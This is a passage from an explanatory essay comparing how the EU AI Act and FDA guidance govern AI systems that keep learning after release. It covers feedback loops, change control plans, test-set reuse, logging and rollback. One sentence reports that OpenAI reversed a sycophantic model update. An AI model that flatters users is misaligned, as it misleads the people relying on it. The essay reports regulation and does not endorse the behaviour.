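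The twelve-month window would remove the first applicants from the training data after a year. But if the software learns from how its hires turn out, each year's data depends partly on whom the previous version shortlisted, so an early mistake could still affect later versions.

A planned change to one system can also make another perform worse. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update to the first program changes its scores, which may make the second program's alarms worse, even though nobody has changed the second program and neither has undergone a substantial modification.

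None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delays the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and applies them to AI built into products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

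The Omnibus also amended Article 43, and the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the changes. However, Schnurr wrote after the political agreement on the Omnibus and still describes the exemption for continued learning as part of the Act. At that time, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

A grace period exempts most systems already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether learning from use counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a hiring tool released in 2026 could keep learning for years while exempt from the rules.

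### What the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a medical device must normally file a new submission with the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

The FDA's latest guidance on these plans for AI devices, issued in August 2025, keeps the three-part structure detailed in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first part lists the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test. The second describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The guidance isn't binding, but once the FDA has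 authorised a plan, the maker must follow it, and selling a device that deviates from the plan is generally illegal.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that detects when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still catching about as many real emergencies. If the new version passes the planned tests, the maker can release it. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to offer prediction as a feature, because the plan didn't include that feature.

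A planned change can also require a new submission. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to evaluate the results against a different reference standard, so the plan no longer covers the update.

### Testing against the original version

The maker tests each update on data that wasn't used in training and generally comes from different sites. It compares the new version with the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails, the maker doesn't release it and records the failure. The maker may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan.

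The comparison with the original can catch gradual drift that the tests on each new Composer checkpoint might miss. But a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a maker tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The FDA therefore suggests that makers explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about reused test data. It also recommends adding or substituting newer data so that the results reflect current patients. A maker looking for early lock-in would need a fixed test to measure change since the original and a fresh one to show whether the model has kept up with changes in its patients.

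Both tests can mislead if the device has influenced the records. Suppose the intensive-care monitor gives 100 alerts, of which 60 are justified, and staff treat 40 of those patients before they become visibly unstable. The records might then show 20 justified alerts and 80 false alarms. A model retrained on them would learn not to give alerts in cases where its alerts had helped. The FDA's guidance has no equivalent of the European rule on feedback loops, but it recommends that makers justify how they determine each patient's true condition, and a reviewer could catch the problem by checking that justification.

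### Approved steps instead of continuous learning

The FDA will consider plans that let a device update itself automatically, and suggests that makers set limits on such updates. But around the time of the 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the American market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time.

One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan in February 2020, before the 2022 law. The plan lets the maker introduce improved versions in steps, but the software doesn't learn from each scan.

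In August 2026, Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reported on GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, whose clearance apparently includes a plan that lets the maker release planned versions without a new submission for each. The headline could mislead, because having such a plan doesn't mean that the software retrains itself.

A plan can also allow different updates at different hospitals if the maker explains which local conditions justify them. Copies of the same device could then come to behave differently because of which patients each hospital happened to treat first. Testing every copy and the original on the same data would show how far they had diverged.

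### Safeguards against early lock-in

Four safeguards would help a maker detect early lock-in or undo it. The two regimes treat them as follows:

| Safeguard | AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference test set | Testing required, but not on a fixed set | Separate test data and comparison with the original recommended |
| Record of the data behind each version | Description of training data and later changes required | Account of how the data for all versions relate recommended |
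| Earlier version kept ready | Optional | Left to the maker |
| Staged or silent trial | Optional | Left to the maker |

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. High-risk systems must also log events automatically, but providers need to keep those logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. If a feedback loop takes a year to become visible, the provider could already have deleted the logs needed to explain it.

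When the FDA issued its 2024 guidance, the quality rules in force required American makers to keep records for a device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release. New rules took effect in February 2026, and the FDA describes their requirements as substantially similar. Neither set of rules clearly requires makers to record every input that shaped each version. If one hospital's data turned out to be wrong, a maker with only a general description of its datasets might not know which versions to withdraw.

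Makers also largely decide for themselves whether to keep an earlier version. Article 15(4) mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. The FDA's guidance lists a plan for returning devices to a previous version among many questions for makers to consider. OpenAI was able to reverse its sycophantic update within days because it still had the old checkpoint.

American law preserves the original version of a device as a point of comparison, even if nobody can run it any more. A company that wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan.

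In a silent trial, a system runs on real cases but nobody sees its output. The trial can also serve as a warm-up period, because it collects records that the system hasn't influenced. It can't reveal a feedback loop, because the loop starts only when people act on the output. A staged release could reveal the loop if randomly chosen hospitals used the learning version while others kept a fixed version. The AI Act permits tests in real-world conditions before release, subject to safeguards, but doesn't require them. The FDA's guidance leaves it to makers to consider whether tests on stored data are enough.

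Both regimes rely heavily on monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* presents it as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, and the FDA expects makers to track safety and performance as they introduce changes. Monitoring can catch a fall in measured accuracy, but it wouldn't show how well the applicants the hiring tool rejected would have done in the job.

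### Notes and stored records

Neither the AI Act's provisions on continued learning nor the FDA's guidance mentions persistent memory or retrieval stores. The Act probably covers both when they are part of a high-risk system, because it regulates whole systems and Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A hiring assistant that keeps notes on past candidates and uses them to judge new ones seems to fit that description, even if its weights never change.

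The FDA's guidance mostly concerns retraining a model. A change in a device's stored notes might still need a submission if it could significantly affect safety, but the guidance doesn't explain how to test such a change. A maker that always tested its device with no stored notes would miss the effects of notes accumulated in hospitals. It would need to test with notes from hospitals that had used the device for months.

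The FDA may address this gap. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Too loose or too strict

The European rules may be too loose because they leave so much to the provider. A company that sells hiring software can describe its future changes broadly, assess that description itself, and then make those changes without a new assessment. The phrase "as far as possible" also sets no measurable limit on feedback loops. The FDA reviews each plan, but in its guidance it doesn't ask for evidence that a device's first data has no lasting effect.

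The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but it acknowledges that a framework can be too strict or too lenient.

In one of the FDA's examples, hospitals would have to wait for the monitor's new ability to predict instability while the maker prepared a submission and the FDA reviewed it. If submissions are expensive, a maker may keep selling an older version that it knows how to improve, in which case the rules create a kind of lock-in.

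RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

The rules can be too strict about which changes need approval and still too loose about the influence of early data. To tighten the rules on early data, regulators could require makers to keep the original version and run it silently on a sample of new cases. This would show whether the updates had helped, without adding restrictions on which updates makers could release.
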